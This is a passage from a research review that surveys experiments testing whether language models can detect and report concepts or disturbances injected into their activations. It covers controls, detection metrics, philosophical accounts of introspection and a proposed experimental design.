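The direction of the vector mattered as well as its size. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". With random vectors, it reported nothing until they were as long as a concept vector at strength 8, and even then it reported something in only 9 of 100 trials. Models that had only been pretrained often gave false alarms, and none named injected concepts more often than it gave false alarms, so the later training that turns a model into an assistant seems to matter.

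A reply that correctly detects and names an injected concept may still be largely made up. When injected with a "constellations" vector, Opus 4.1 reported Orion and the Big Dipper appearing vividly in its processing. The experiment can confirm that a constellations vector was injected, but Lindsey warns that the model's descriptions of what the injection was like may be embellishment.

### Answers that drift towards "yes"

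An injected vector might make a model more likely to say yes to any question. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same vectors while asking Opus 4.1 unrelated questions that it normally answers with no. The model didn't say yes more often.

A much smaller model fails the same kind of check. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, injected concepts into Llama 3.1 8B at the words of a single sentence and asked the model whether it had detected a thought there. They measured how much the injection raised the logit of "yes" relative to "no". By that measure, the strongest injections at layer 0 gave 97.3% accuracy. But injection raised "yes" about as much on factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater (3.22 logits on average), as on the detection question (3.19). Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two rises correlated at 0.999.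 The model would also usually still have answered "no", because "no" led by 3.96 logits without an injection, which is more than the average rise.

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated Lindsey's experiment on two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 3.6% to 53.9% of trials and Llama in 4.3% to 31.7%. Neither model gave a false alarm in its sham trials (30 for Qwen, 50 for Llama). These rates exclude incoherent replies and include reports that didn't name the right concept, so they aren't comparable with Lindsey's 20%.

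The models showed little bias toward saying yes on simple factual questions, but much more on questions that resembled the real one, which was whether they had received a thought. At many layers, an injection made them say yes just as often when asked whether a different model had received a thought. Lederman and Mahowald therefore concentrated on the layers where this happened less. Even there, at layer 30 and strength 6, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and in 16.3% of coherent replies it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Some of the original detection rate therefore can't count as detection, but Qwen said yes to the real question more often than to any of these, and Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the effect at those layers is real.

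Control questions with obvious answers can hide a bias, as figures from *Latent Introspection* illustrate. In this study, researchers injected a concept during an earlier turn and removed it before asking a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model about it. They measured the probability of "yes" after the words "The answer is", averaged over nine concepts, rather than sampling replies. With the plain question, the injection raised this probability from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the injection raised it from 0.8% to 39.9%.

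Questions with clear answers can miss a general bias towards "yes" if the model is certain enough of its answers. The probability of "yes" on these questions moved by less than 0.2 percentage points, but the push needed to go from 0.8% to 39.9%, about 4.4 logits, would raise a probability of 0.001% only to 0.08%. Questions without a clear answer, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, are a better control. The same push would raise a probability of 50% to nearly 99%, but the average for such questions moved by at most 8 points. A uniform push towards "yes" therefore can't explain the result, unless large movements in opposite directions cancelled out. Some narrower bias might, because the probability of "yes" moved by up to 25.8 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Lindsey's control with Opus 4.1 also used questions that the model normally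 answers with "no", so how large a bias it could have missed depends on how certain the model was of those answers.

Scores depended heavily on how the question was worded. The researchers tried 24 prompts and scored each by averaging the probability of "yes" with an injection and of "no" without one. The best prompt, which scored 84%, asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient and included a long passage of meaningless Latin filler. It did not mention activations. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document that had helped Qwen lowered the score from 75.2% to 37.9%, mainly because false alarms rose to 97%. Results from a single prompt are therefore weak evidence of what a model can detect. The question about salience is also easier to answer correctly without introspection, since a planted concept may simply be salient.

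### Naming a concept while its vector is active

Injecting a vector for volcanoes makes the word "volcanoes" more likely in any text. A model that has reported an injection may therefore name the right concept by a causal bypass, without having recognised it. Lindsey accepts that correct naming is unsurprising once a model has reported an injection, and considers the initial report the interesting part. But the model might also report an injection because that is the easiest way to produce the word. To test this, Lindsey changed the prompt to let Opus 4.1 discuss any concept if it detected nothing. The model still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

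Lederman and Mahowald studied the wrong names that models gave for injected concepts. "Apple" made up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong names and was also Llama's most common mistake, at 21.3%. This looks like a default guess, because Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97% when the prompt is just "Name a word". The wrong names in general were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. If a model had partial access to the content of an injection, its mistakes should be related to the right answer, such as "mountain" for "volcano". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that the model detects something unusual without identifying what it is.

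The timing of the replies fits this account. Qwen's wrong guesses appeared about 12 words into a reply, whereas correct names appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 when it was at layer 35. Perhaps the vector takes time to push the reply away from "apple". In another version, the researchers stopped the injection before the model began to reply. The detection rate hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was at layer 50 or later.

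For injections at layers 20 to 40, however, stopping early made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. At those layers, an active vector can't have supplied the name, although its traces in the model's stored keys and values might have. In a further experiment, the researchers put the concept's name into the conversation beforehand, which raised correct naming by up to 17.7 points and detection by up to 11.4. They take this as more evidence that naming and detection are separate, but it is weaker than the rest because the conversation already contained the answer.

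The researchers behind *Latent Introspection* removed two sources of leakage at once. The vector was no longer active when they asked the question, and the model had to choose a digit from a shuffled list of nine concepts, so a tendency to say "bread" was no help. They measured the result as mutual information:

I = Σ P(i, j) · log₂ [ P(i, j) / (P(i) · P(j)) ]

where i is the injected concept, j is the concept the model picks, and the sum runs over all pairs. The result is 0 bits if the picks have nothing to do with the injections and log₂ 9 = 3.17 bits if they are always right. The Qwen model reached 0.61 bits with the plain prompt and 1.05 with the informative document. A gain of 1.05 bits is equivalent to narrowing nine equally likely concepts down to between four and five.

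Accuracy on individual concepts varied widely around the average. With the informative document, the model identified "programming" 99.7% of the time and "truth" 95.6%, partly because it favoured those two answers regardless of which concept was injected. It identified "bread" 0.2% of the time. These figures are logit-lens readings from layer 62 of 64, which are closer to probe results than to self-reports. The information drops in the last two layers, so the figures overstate how accurately the model would have reported the concepts.

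Lederman and Mahowald object that a trace of the concept can persist without the model recognising it. The researchers accept this, and identification was in fact best, at 1.66 bits, with a poetic prompt under which yes-or-no detection was no better than chance. The researchers claim only that later processing reads the planted concept and that the model's answers carry information about it, which they call "concept-specific intervention reporting".

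### Locating an injection and comparing strengths

Hahami and colleagues found that injections could push Llama 3.1 8B towards "yes" whatever the question was, so they switched to questions that such a push wouldn't help the model answer. They showed it ten numbered sentences, injected a concept into one and asked which sentence it was. They did this for each sentence in turn, so the right answer changed while the text stayed the same. Llama was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

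For the second task, they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths, asked which injection was stronger, and then swapped the strengths. The model was right 83% of the time with strengths of 3 and 7 at layer 3, compared with 50% for chance. It did worse when the strengths were closer together, at 3 and 5.

Only early injections worked:

| Task | Injection layer | Accuracy | Chance |
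| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locating, strength 5 | 2 | 88% | 10% |
| Locating, strength 5 | 3 | 76% | 10% |
| Locating, strength 8 | 4 | 65% | 10% |
| Comparing 3 and 7 | 3 | 83% | 50% |
| Comparing, all strength pairs | 15 to 30 | 47% on average | 50% |

Hahami and colleagues traced the signal in a simpler version with five sentences. After an injection at layer 2, all 32 attention heads in layer 3 shifted their attention most strongly towards the altered sentence. Using the logit lens, the researchers could read the right sentence number 28% of the time at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20, while the disturbance itself faded. A late injection leaves too few layers for the number to emerge. In Lindsey's experiment, injection worked best at a much later layer, probably because the vector stayed active during the reply, so attention didn't have to carry the signal from earlier words.

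These results show that a failed yes-or-no test is weak evidence of what information a model has. Llama gave no sign of detection in the first experiment, yet it could use the same kind of injection to pick out a sentence. The results don't show that the model monitors its own states, because every head in layer 3 reacted to the altered sentence, and a model that tends to name whatever sentence stands out would score well here. Injecting at such early layers may also be similar to changing the words, as it may have been in the similar experiment by Rubin and colleagues.

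### Disturbances that have no meaning

In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations*, Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues (2026) used random disturbances instead of concepts, so there was no concept to leak. They tested eight open models of 8 to 36 billion parameters with two kinds of disturbance, applied at every layer to the tokens of one sentence. Dropout, which is sometimes used in training, sets each activation value to zero with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p to compensate. Gaussian noise adds a random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation σ to each value.

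When the researchers disturbed one of two sentences and asked which, every model reached about 80% accuracy or more if the disturbance was strong enough, and most reached 100%. They also disturbed one of a pair of sentences while asking ordinary questions about the pair, such as which sentence was about animals. A model that always picked the disturbed sentence would get half of these questions right. Each model had a range of strengths at which it could locate the disturbance and still answer more than 95% of the ordinary questions correctly. At least for these models and disturbances, this rules out the explanation left open by Hahami and colleagues' result, that a disturbance makes a model pick the disturbed sentence whatever the question. For most of the models, the researchers also ruled out that the model picked the disturbed sentence because it seemed less probable as text.

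They then showed the models a single sentence and asked whether it had been disturbed. Without a disturbance, no model said yes more than 12.6% of the time. At the strongest disturbances, most models said yes at least 66% of the time for dropout and 95.9% for noise. On questions whose answer was no, such as whether the sentence was in French, disturbed models said yes at most 17.1% of the time. Three of the eight models were worse at detecting a disturbance in a single sentence. One of these, Olmo 3.1 32B, rarely said yes although it could locate disturbances accurately.

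This seems to conflict with *Latent Introspection*, where random noise of the same size as a concept vector raised the probability of "yes" by only 0.24 points on average, compared with 21.1 for real concepts. The results may differ because the studies asked different questions. *Latent Introspection* mostly asked about concepts or thoughts, so a model that registered noise could correctly answer that it had detected no thought. Fornasiere and colleagues asked about a perturbation. They also disturbed every layer, whereas *Latent Introspection* added noise only to the middle third.

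Naming the type of disturbance was much harder. Only two models, both from the Qwen family, got better at identifying both dropout and noise as the disturbances grew stronger. Qwen3-32B strongly favoured the answer "dropout". Between the weakest and strongest settings, its accuracy rose from 95.8% to 99.0% on dropout and from 4.4% to 14.5% on noise, or from about 50% to 57% on an even mix. With the synonyms "masking" and "jitter" as labels, it had no strong preference and identified the strongest noise 86.7% of the time. None of 50 control pairs of labels, such as "vanilla" and "chocolate", produced the same pattern.

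Most of the models could learn the distinction from a few labelled examples in the prompt. The two Qwen models learned less well when the researchers swapped the labels, which suggests that they already connected the right words with the right disturbances. Fornasiere and colleagues note that a simple probe could probably separate dropout from noise. They can't explain how a model connects the difference with the words, since the models' technical reports don't mention using either disturbance in training. These results are the best evidence so far that a report can depend on how activations have changed when there is no planted word to repeat, but the evidence that models can name the disturbance comes from two related models.

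### From planted states to natural ones

Planted states usually don't fit their context. A volcano vector has nothing to do with a conversation about introspection, whereas a model's "Texas" state is relevant when it works out that Dallas is in Texas. Lindsey suggests that the simplest mechanism behind Opus 4.1's success is one that detects activations that are unexpected in context. Such a mechanism would not react to the "Texas" state. Planted states are also unusually strong. Those that Lederman and Mahowald planted in Qwen were 3.5 to 6 times as large as the difference in activations that a concept-related prompt makes.

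Models also do worse when they aren't told what to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, injecting a concept raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of that concept. Ferrara altered models while they answered ordinary benchmark questions and found that they detected the changes no better than chance.

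Singh and colleagues question whether models recognize these states as internal. They found that models couldn't reliably distinguish an injection from a manipulation of the input, so success may reflect a general reaction to anything unusual. *Latent Introspection* replies that changing the input also changes the activations, so a model might detect a real internal change and be wrong only about its source. In another of Lindsey's experiments, models could name a concept injected at the words of an unrelated sentence and still copy the sentence exactly. Leakage may explain the naming, but the correct copy shows that the vector hadn't overwritten the text.

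Lindsey's test of prior intentions comes closer to a natural state. The experimenter asks the model what word comes to mind when it reads a sentence, but writes the model's answer, such as "bread", for it. When asked whether it meant to say that, the model usually says it was an accident. If the experimenter adds a "bread" vector to the activations at the earlier sentence, Opus 4.1 more often accepts the word as its own and invents a reason for having thought of it. A vector for a different word didn't have this effect, and neither did a "bread" vector added after the answer. The effect was strongest at a layer slightly more than halfway through the model. Adding the vector at the layer that had worked best for detecting thoughts had no effect, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

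The model's answer about its intention therefore depends on its activations before the word appeared. Lindsey interprets this as the model checking the word against an earlier plan. The model might instead check whether "bread" fits the preceding sentence, which the vector makes seem to be about bread. Asking the model what the sentence is about, with the vector in place, would help distinguish these explanations.

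Some evidence suggests that concept vectors resemble states that models produce themselves. Lindsey told models to think about a word such as "aquariums" while copying an unrelated sentence. Their activations were more similar to the "aquariums" vector than when they were told not to think about aquariums. Lindsey did not ask the models to report this state, so the experiment shows only that they use the vector's direction.

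Planting a vector also doesn't test either of the examples of activation introspection that Naphade and colleagues gave, circuit engagement and layer-wise agreement. Those describe how a computation unfolds, whereas a planted vector adds a concept or a disturbance. A model could detect, name and locate every injected vector and still be unable to report whether its layers had agreed. An experimenter could adapt the method by planting a rival answer in the middle layers, measuring how far agreement drops, and asking the model about agreement instead of thoughts.

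### Shiller's replication across many models

*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 4 December 2026) reviews a year of these results and reproduces existing experiments on a wide range of models. Shiller calls the current results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection. Lindsey credited Shiller with inspiring one of the original paper's control experiments.

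Shiller also examines how correct answers relate to models' habit of denying that they have mental states. A model with that habit may answer no when asked about injected thoughts, regardless of what it has detected, so a low detection rate could reflect the denial. Lederman and Mahowald found signs of this in trials where Qwen and Llama denied an injection. The logit lens at middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times more than in sham trials, and the difference shrank in the late layers. A prompt that weakens the habit can also raise the detection rate without making the model more sensitive to injections.

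Shiller's case against introspection depends partly on the assumption that current training methods are unlikely to produce it. On that assumption, rival explanations are preferable when they account for similar data. Someone who expected training to produce introspection would want those explanations to account for the remaining results too, such as Fornasiere and colleagues' findings on dropout and noise.

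The rival explanations also come from tests on open models, while Shiller thinks the most plausible candidates are models that only their developers can test this way. Opus 4.1 might differ from Llama 3.1 8B, whose apparent detection came entirely from a bias towards "yes". Shiller argues that researchers with access to such models now have to show that difference. Anthropic could start by asking Claude the question about the cow.

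## What a correct report must rule out to count as evidence

The question about the cow tests only whether a model tends to say yes, and a model can give a correct report for several other reasons. Suppose a model reports that a particular circuit did most of the work behind its last answer, and measurements confirm this. To conclude that the model read its own state, an experimenter has to accept five further claims, each with its own control:

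| Claim | How the report could be right if the claim is false | Control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model would have answered differently without the state | It always gives this answer | Sham trials |
| The text doesn't reveal the state | It inferred the answer from the question or from its own reply | An outside observer with the same text |
| The report responds to this state in particular | It reacts to any disturbance | Other perturbations that do equal damage |
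| The state itself causes the report | The intervention changes the report by another route, a causal bypass | Interventions that separate the two routes |
| The model represents the state as its own | The state triggers the words directly, like a reflex | Cases where the state and its usual trigger come apart |

A correct report that fails one of these controls may still be introspective, but its accuracy is not evidence that it is. If a model could infer the answer from the text, for example, it could have been just as accurate without reading its own state. The table largely overlaps with Lindsey's criteria but is arranged by what an experimenter has to do.

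### Hits, false alarms and the observer's score

Sham trials show how often a model reports a state that isn't there. Let H be the hit rate, the share of intervention trials in which the model reports an intervention, and let F be the false-alarm rate, the share of sham trials in which it does the same. Psychologists who study perception combine them as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.02) is −2.05. A model that says yes equally often in both kinds of trial scores 0, however often that is.

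Suppose a model has a hit rate (H) of 0.30 and a false-alarm rate (F) of 0.02. Then d′ = −0.52 + 2.05 = 1.53. Ferrara also reports AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen intervention trial scores higher than a randomly chosen sham trial, with ties counting as half. For yes-or-no answers, AUROC equals (1 + H − F) / 2, which is 0.64 here.

d′ and AUROC can respond quite differently to the same change in the false-alarm rate. If the rate fell from 2% to 0.5%, d′ would rise to 2.05, but AUROC only to 0.65. With no false alarms, d′ would be infinite, so Ferrara replaces a rate of zero with 1/(2N), where N is the number of trials. A high d′ based on zero false alarms therefore depends partly on how many sham trials the experimenter ran.

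Now suppose the model had written a short reply before the question, and the intervention made some of these replies odd. The experimenter shows the transcripts to an observer, such as an unaltered copy of the model, and asks whether someone had altered the writer. The observer gets a hit rate of 0.28 and a false-alarm rate of 0.02, so its d′ is −0.58 + 2.05 = 1.47. The model's d′ is only 0.06 higher, so nearly all of its success could have come from the text rather than from introspection.

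Even that small advantage might be luck. If the model and the observer had separate trials, each would need about 4,000 intervention trials before a gap between 30% and 28% exceeded two standard errors. Comparing them on the same transcripts would be more efficient. The experimenter could also check whether they succeed on the same trials, as they mostly should if the model is only using the text.

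### What an observer can tell about a model's temperature

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Gemini Pro 1.0 to write a short sentence about elephants and then judge whether its own sampling temperature was high or low. At a temperature of 0.5, it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered "low" because the sentence was simple and factual. At 1.5, it wrote about relentless hordes stampeding across flood plains for love and answered "high" because the imagery was unconventional.

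Comșa and Shanahan count a model's correct report of its sampling temperature as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature influenced a sentence the model wrote and the model reached its report by reasoning about that sentence. They don't count Gemini's account of how it wrote a poem, in which it claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. That account probably imitated how human writers describe their work and had no causal link to the model's processing. Comșa and Shanahan chose their examples to clarify a concept and did not measure how often Gemini was right.

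An observer could have drawn the same conclusion from the text about elephants, as Song and colleagues argue in their reply. In their experiment, models judged their own temperature no better than other models did. Accuracy never beat chance, even though every sentence was generated at a temperature of at most 0.5 or at least 1.5, which should have made the task easy. Because the models showed no ability to judge temperature, either their own or another model's, their equal performance is weaker evidence than it would have been at high accuracy.

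Temperature is also an unlikely target for introspection because the software applies it to the model's scores after the last block. No activation represents it directly, and its only trace is in the tokens that the software picks. A model could perhaps detect that it had assigned low probability to its own words, but a second copy of the same model could detect this too by reading the same text.

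The choice of observer matters. Binder and colleagues used a different model that had learned from the same examples of behaviour. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that two models can differ in their training data or in how they learn, so one might predict itself better only because its guesses resemble its own behaviour more than the other model's guesses do. They instead compare a model with nearly identical models, such as versions of OLMo that differ only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

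They tested 21 open models on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. For each pair, they calculated the model's preference directly:

Δdirect = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

They also asked the model which sentence was better English and measured how strongly it preferred one answer. If a model has privileged access, its stated preferences should match its own Δdirect better than a near-twin's. They did not, and they matched another model's Δdirect significantly worse only when the two models had little in common. This experiment concerns the probabilities a model assigns to text, not its activations, but a near-twin observer would be just as useful in a test of activation introspection.

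An identical copy of the model can't serve as a stricter observer on ordinary inputs. Given the same text, it computes the same activations and would give the same report, so the original could never have an advantage. The copy becomes useful when the experimenter changes the original's activations and gives the copy only the text. If the original still reports more accurately, the difference must come from the change.

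### Noticing that something is wrong

A model that beats both sham trials and an observer may still be reacting to disturbance in general. To test this, an experimenter can compare the intervention with a random one that does the same amount of damage. Making the two vectors equally long isn't enough, because a random direction usually does less damage than a meaningful one of the same length. Ferrara therefore adjusts the strength of the random vector until both interventions change the model's next-word predictions by the same amount on average:

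damage = average of JS(pₛ, p′ₛ) over the positions s

where pₛ and p′ₛ are the predictions at position s before and after the intervention, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If a model reports the random vector just as often, its report isn't specific to the state the experimenter meant to test. It might still be a report of a disturbance.

Singh and colleagues added a third condition to Lindsey's design, which produces an unusual state without directly editing the activations. In this condition, a long passage before the question tells the model that it is obsessed with some concept, that everything is about this concept and that it must mention the concept in every reply. In one version of the test, the model could answer only that a thought had been injected or that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B reported an injection in 48.5% of trials with the obsessive prompt, compared with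 10.9% of trials with an injection and none of the trials without any manipulation. Without the obsessive-prompt condition, the other two rates would look like modest but real detection.

In another version, the models could also answer that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one wording of this question, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What happened | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
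| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Obsessive prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

With the other wording, Llama tended to choose "injected thought", and Qwen3-32B mostly answered that nothing had happened. Singh and colleagues conclude that success in the original design could come from a general sensitivity to irregularity.

Llama's answers in the table only weakly distinguish the source of the disturbance. When it reported either kind of manipulation, it chose "injected thought" in 52% of injection trials and 38% of prompt trials, and the results varied widely between concepts. More strangely, the bottom row shows that Llama answered "nothing" in 55% of trials even though the manipulation was written out in text it was given. A model that misses this may not have understood the task, so its errors are weaker evidence about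 its access to its activations than they seem.

Singh and colleagues' result shows that a correct report of an injection isn't necessarily about the injection, though they don't require a model to identify the source of a change to count as introspecting.

### Ferrara's test of eight models

Ferrara's August 2026 study combines these controls. Ferrara altered the residual stream at one layer, a single attention head or a single sparse-autoencoder feature, for example by zeroing, scaling or replacing values. Models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters then had to report whether their computation had changed and how confident they were. Some also had to name the layer, which they usually declined to do. In some runs the alteration continued while the model read the question, and in others it stopped beforehand.

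Over 11,216 pairs of intervention and sham trials, the AUROC was about 0.5007, where 0.5 is chance, and d′ was 0.0039. Failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none, so Ferrara also ran an equivalence test to find how large an effect the data could exclude. It excluded an AUROC more than 0.15 percentage points over chance, or above 0.5015 (p < 0.0001).

All of these pairs come from two models, Qwen2.5-7B (7,570 pairs) and Mistral-7B (3,646), so the tight bound applies only to them. The evidence on all eight models consists of 508 pairs at layer 16. Their pooled d′ was 0, but estimates for individual models ranged from −0.43 to 0.53. Two of the models supplied only 22 pairs together because most of their replies were unusable. Ferrara varied the layer and the altered object more widely in three models and found an AUROC of 0.5036 over 1,113 pairs.

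The bound is also less informative about access than its precision suggests. Qwen's answer was that nothing had changed in essentially every trial. In the eight-model comparison, Mistral's answer was that something had changed in 94.9% of intervention trials and 89.5% of sham trials. A model that gives nearly the same answer every time will score close to 0.5 almost regardless of what happens inside it. Ferrara can therefore confidently conclude that the yes-or-no answers are useless for monitoring these two models, but not that the models have no access to the change.

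Qwen answered "no change" in every trial, but its stated confidence averaged 0.858 in sham trials and 0.620 in intervention trials. Confidence alone separated the two kinds of trial with an AUROC of 0.647 (95% interval 0.572 to 0.723). Ferrara singled out this result as the largest of eight, so it may be somewhat inflated. Lower confidence could also be a general effect of damage, since intervention trials were compared only with sham trials.

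To check that there was something to report, Ferrara trained linear probes on activations from the two 7-billion-parameter models. At the altered layer, the probes identified interventions with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral, and at the later layers tested they made no errors on 48 held-out examples. As a positive control, Ferrara fine-tuned a copy of Qwen to report when a random direction had replaced its activations at the first three tokens. With 100 directions it had not been trained on, the copy answered correctly in all 100 intervention trials and all 100 sham trials (d′ = 5.15). This shows that the scoring registers clear reports, but not that it would catch a faint signal in an untrained model.

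More surprisingly, GLM-4-9B and Phi-4 reported a change more often with a random vector than with the targeted intervention. GLM-4-9B reported one in 38.0% of trials with a random vector, 6.7% with the targeted intervention and 4.5% of sham trials. Comparing the random vector with the sham trials gives a d′ of about 1.4. For Phi-4, the rates were 58.0% with a random vector and 29.5% with the targeted intervention. Ferrara concludes that reports respond to disturbance and not to the particular object altered. But adding a random vector also alters a model's computation, so the headline finding that no model could tell whether its computation had been altered is too broad.

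The random vectors weren't well matched for damage, however. In Qwen the match was close (0.231 against 0.234 for the intervention), but in Mistral the random vector did about 40% more damage, and for the other six models Ferrara matched only the vectors' length. GLM-4's reaction may therefore reflect a much larger disturbance. The outside observer, an unaltered copy of the same model, was also the weakest of the three Ferrara had planned. When the question came before any answer, it saw only the prompt. This weakness matters little for the targeted interventions, because no report beat the sham trials.

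Positive results in other studies often came from larger models, including Claude Opus 4.1, Llama 3.1 405B and Qwen3-235B. Size may matter, but it can't fully explain the difference, because most of the much smaller models that Fornasiere and colleagues tested could detect noise. They disturbed every layer, whereas Ferrara altered one object at a time. Most of Ferrara's trials also used layer 16, while Lindsey searched for the layers and strengths that worked best, as did Singh and colleagues. The informative document in *Latent Introspection* showed that wording can matter as much. These studies differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of size.

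### When the intervention bypasses the state

A report can depend on an intervention without depending on the state that the intervention was meant to change. Suppose an experimenter weakens a circuit, and the model correctly reports that the circuit contributed less than usual. Weakening the circuit may also have made the answer less certain, and the model might have inferred the reduced contribution from that uncertainty alone. The intervention would then have caused an accurate report, but the model would have given the same report if the experimenter had weakened a different circuit.

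Reporting that an injection occurred seems less vulnerable to this problem than naming the planted concept, since a vector for volcanoes has no obvious connection to the idea of an injection. But the vector can still make "yes" more likely or change how the model interprets the question. Stopping the intervention before the question removes the effect on interpretation, except for any that persists through the stored keys and values.

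Ferrara proposes a way to estimate how much of a result comes from the intervention's direct effect on the output. The experimenter repeats the test at several strengths and extrapolates to the point where the intervention no longer changes the model's next-word predictions. Let m be the overall difference between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and m₀ the difference that remains at that point. The share due to direct effects is then

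λ = 1 − m₀ / m

In the earlier example, m = 0.30 − 0.02 = 0.28. If the extrapolated difference were 0.07, λ would be 0.75, so three quarters of the apparent detection would disappear along with the effect on the output. Ferrara couldn't calculate λ for the tested models because m was close to zero, and dividing by it would have amplified noise. A low λ wouldn't rule out every bypass, since an intervention can affect several internal states while leaving the next word unchanged.

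### Representing a state or reacting to it

Singh and colleagues imagine an alarm that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector is too long. It could pass the controls described so far, since it gives few false alarms, it uses information that isn't in the text, and the altered state causes the message. They doubt that this is introspection, because the vector's length might trigger the message without anything in the model representing the alteration. They compare the alarm to a bimetallic strip, whose bending with temperature is easy to explain without saying that the strip represents temperature.

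They say they have no direct test for second-order representation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another, but they suggest several signs of it. A representation of abnormal processing should respond to many kinds of abnormality, not only to long vectors. Other parts of the model should use it as information about the model's own processing, for example to express doubt about an answer. It should also track abnormality when vector length, the usual cue, does not. An experimenter could test this by altering a vector and then rescaling it to its original length, or by lengthening a vector where the change in length doesn't make it abnormal. A representation that tracked only length would miss the abnormality in the first case and wrongly indicate one in the second.

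This demand comes from one family of philosophical accounts, in which introspection requires one mental state to be about another. David Armstrong and William Lycan treat introspection as an inner sense that scans mental states, while David Rosenthal treats it as having thoughts about them. Singh and colleagues criticize the idea that language models have a dedicated ability to introspect in this way.

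Other accounts require less. Peter Carruthers argues that people know their own minds through the same kind of inference they use to understand others. Alex Byrne argues that a person can find out whether they believe something by considering whether it is true, without looking inward. Comșa and Shanahan's definition, which belongs with the inferential accounts, requires an accurate description of an internal state and a causal link between the state and the description, but not privileged access. By that standard, Gemini's reasoning about its elephant sentence resembles what people do when they explain their own behaviour.

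Song and colleagues prefer a stricter definition on practical grounds, because asking a model about itself offers no advantage if an outside evaluator could infer as much with the same resources. By the same practical standard, a reliable alarm could be very useful even if it represented nothing. Naphade and colleagues' definition falls between these positions. It treats introspection as a hidden computation over the model's policy and parameters, which excludes guessing a temperature from a finished sentence but doesn't require second-order representation.

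### A test for reported circuit engagement

The following design applies all of these controls to circuit engagement, the share of an answer's lead over a rival that depends on a circuit. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude 3.5 Haiku reached "Austin" partly by way of Texas and partly by a more direct route. Suppose a model's answer to this question leads by 4.0 logits, and each route supplies 2.0. An experimenter could strengthen the route through the state to 3.0 and weaken the direct route to 1.0. If the contributions add up, engagement of the state route rises from 50% to 75%, but the answer and its lead stay the same. The experimenter would adjust the strengths until the rest of the model's next-word predictions were almost unchanged too.

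Each conversation would contain two such questions, for example about Dallas and Oakland. The experimenter would toss a coin to decide which answer to alter. With all interventions stopped, the model would then say in which answer it had relied more on identifying the state first, or that there was no difference. In half of the conversations, the experimenter would instead ask where it had relied on this less, so a model that always picked the more noticeable answer would fail. The text is the same whichever way the coin falls, so an observer who reads it could only guess which answer was altered. A nearly identical, unaltered model should still take the test, in case the output was imperfectly adjusted.

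Four kinds of alteration would separate the main explanations. For the question about relying more on the state, they predict these choices:

| Alteration to one answer | Model that tracks engagement | Model that tracks activity | Model that detects disturbance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State route stronger, direct route weaker | Altered answer | Altered answer | Altered answer |
| State route weaker, direct route stronger | Other answer | Other answer | Altered answer |
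| "Texas" features stronger but cut off from "Austin", direct route stronger | Other answer | Altered answer | Altered answer |
| Unrelated circuit disturbed equally | No difference | No difference | Altered answer |

Cutting "Texas" off from "Austin" tests for the most likely bypass, in which stronger "Texas" features could draw the model toward reporting "Texas" as soon as the question mentions a state, even if they had contributed nothing to the answer "Austin". With the connection cut, the features are more active than usual but their engagement is close to zero, so a model that reports their prominence will choose wrongly. The experimenter would have to block only the features' effect on the components that promote "Austin", leaving the features intact so that the model could still use them when processing later words.

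Disturbing the unrelated circuit provides a strict false-alarm rate. The disturbance should change later activations as much as the main intervention does, without changing the answer. Suppose the model picks the altered answer in 60% of conversations with a stronger state route and 20% of those with an unrelated disturbance. Then d′, the difference between the z-scores of these two rates, is 0.25 + 0.84 = 1.09. Sham conversations, in which neither answer is altered and both have similar engagement, would show how often the model claims a difference anyway.

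An experimenter could look for second-order representation by repeating the test on another pair of routes, such as the estimate and the last-digit table used in addition, without giving the model further instruction. They could also search for later components whose removal reduces the accuracy of the reports to chance but leaves the model just as good at naming capitals. Singh and colleagues regard such a separable mechanism as a sign of second-order representation, though not as part of its definition. Another sign would be that the model uses the information, for instance by asking to check an answer that relied on a route it has been told is unreliable.

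If the model fails, a probe on the stored keys and values can test whether the difference was available when the model generated later words, and a copy trained to report the difference can test whether the questions and scoring work. If the model passes, it should also be tested on unaltered answers whose engagement differs naturally, because strengthened routes may be easier to detect than ordinary ones. An observer could often guess these natural differences from the wording, so these trials count as evidence only where the model does better than the near-twin.

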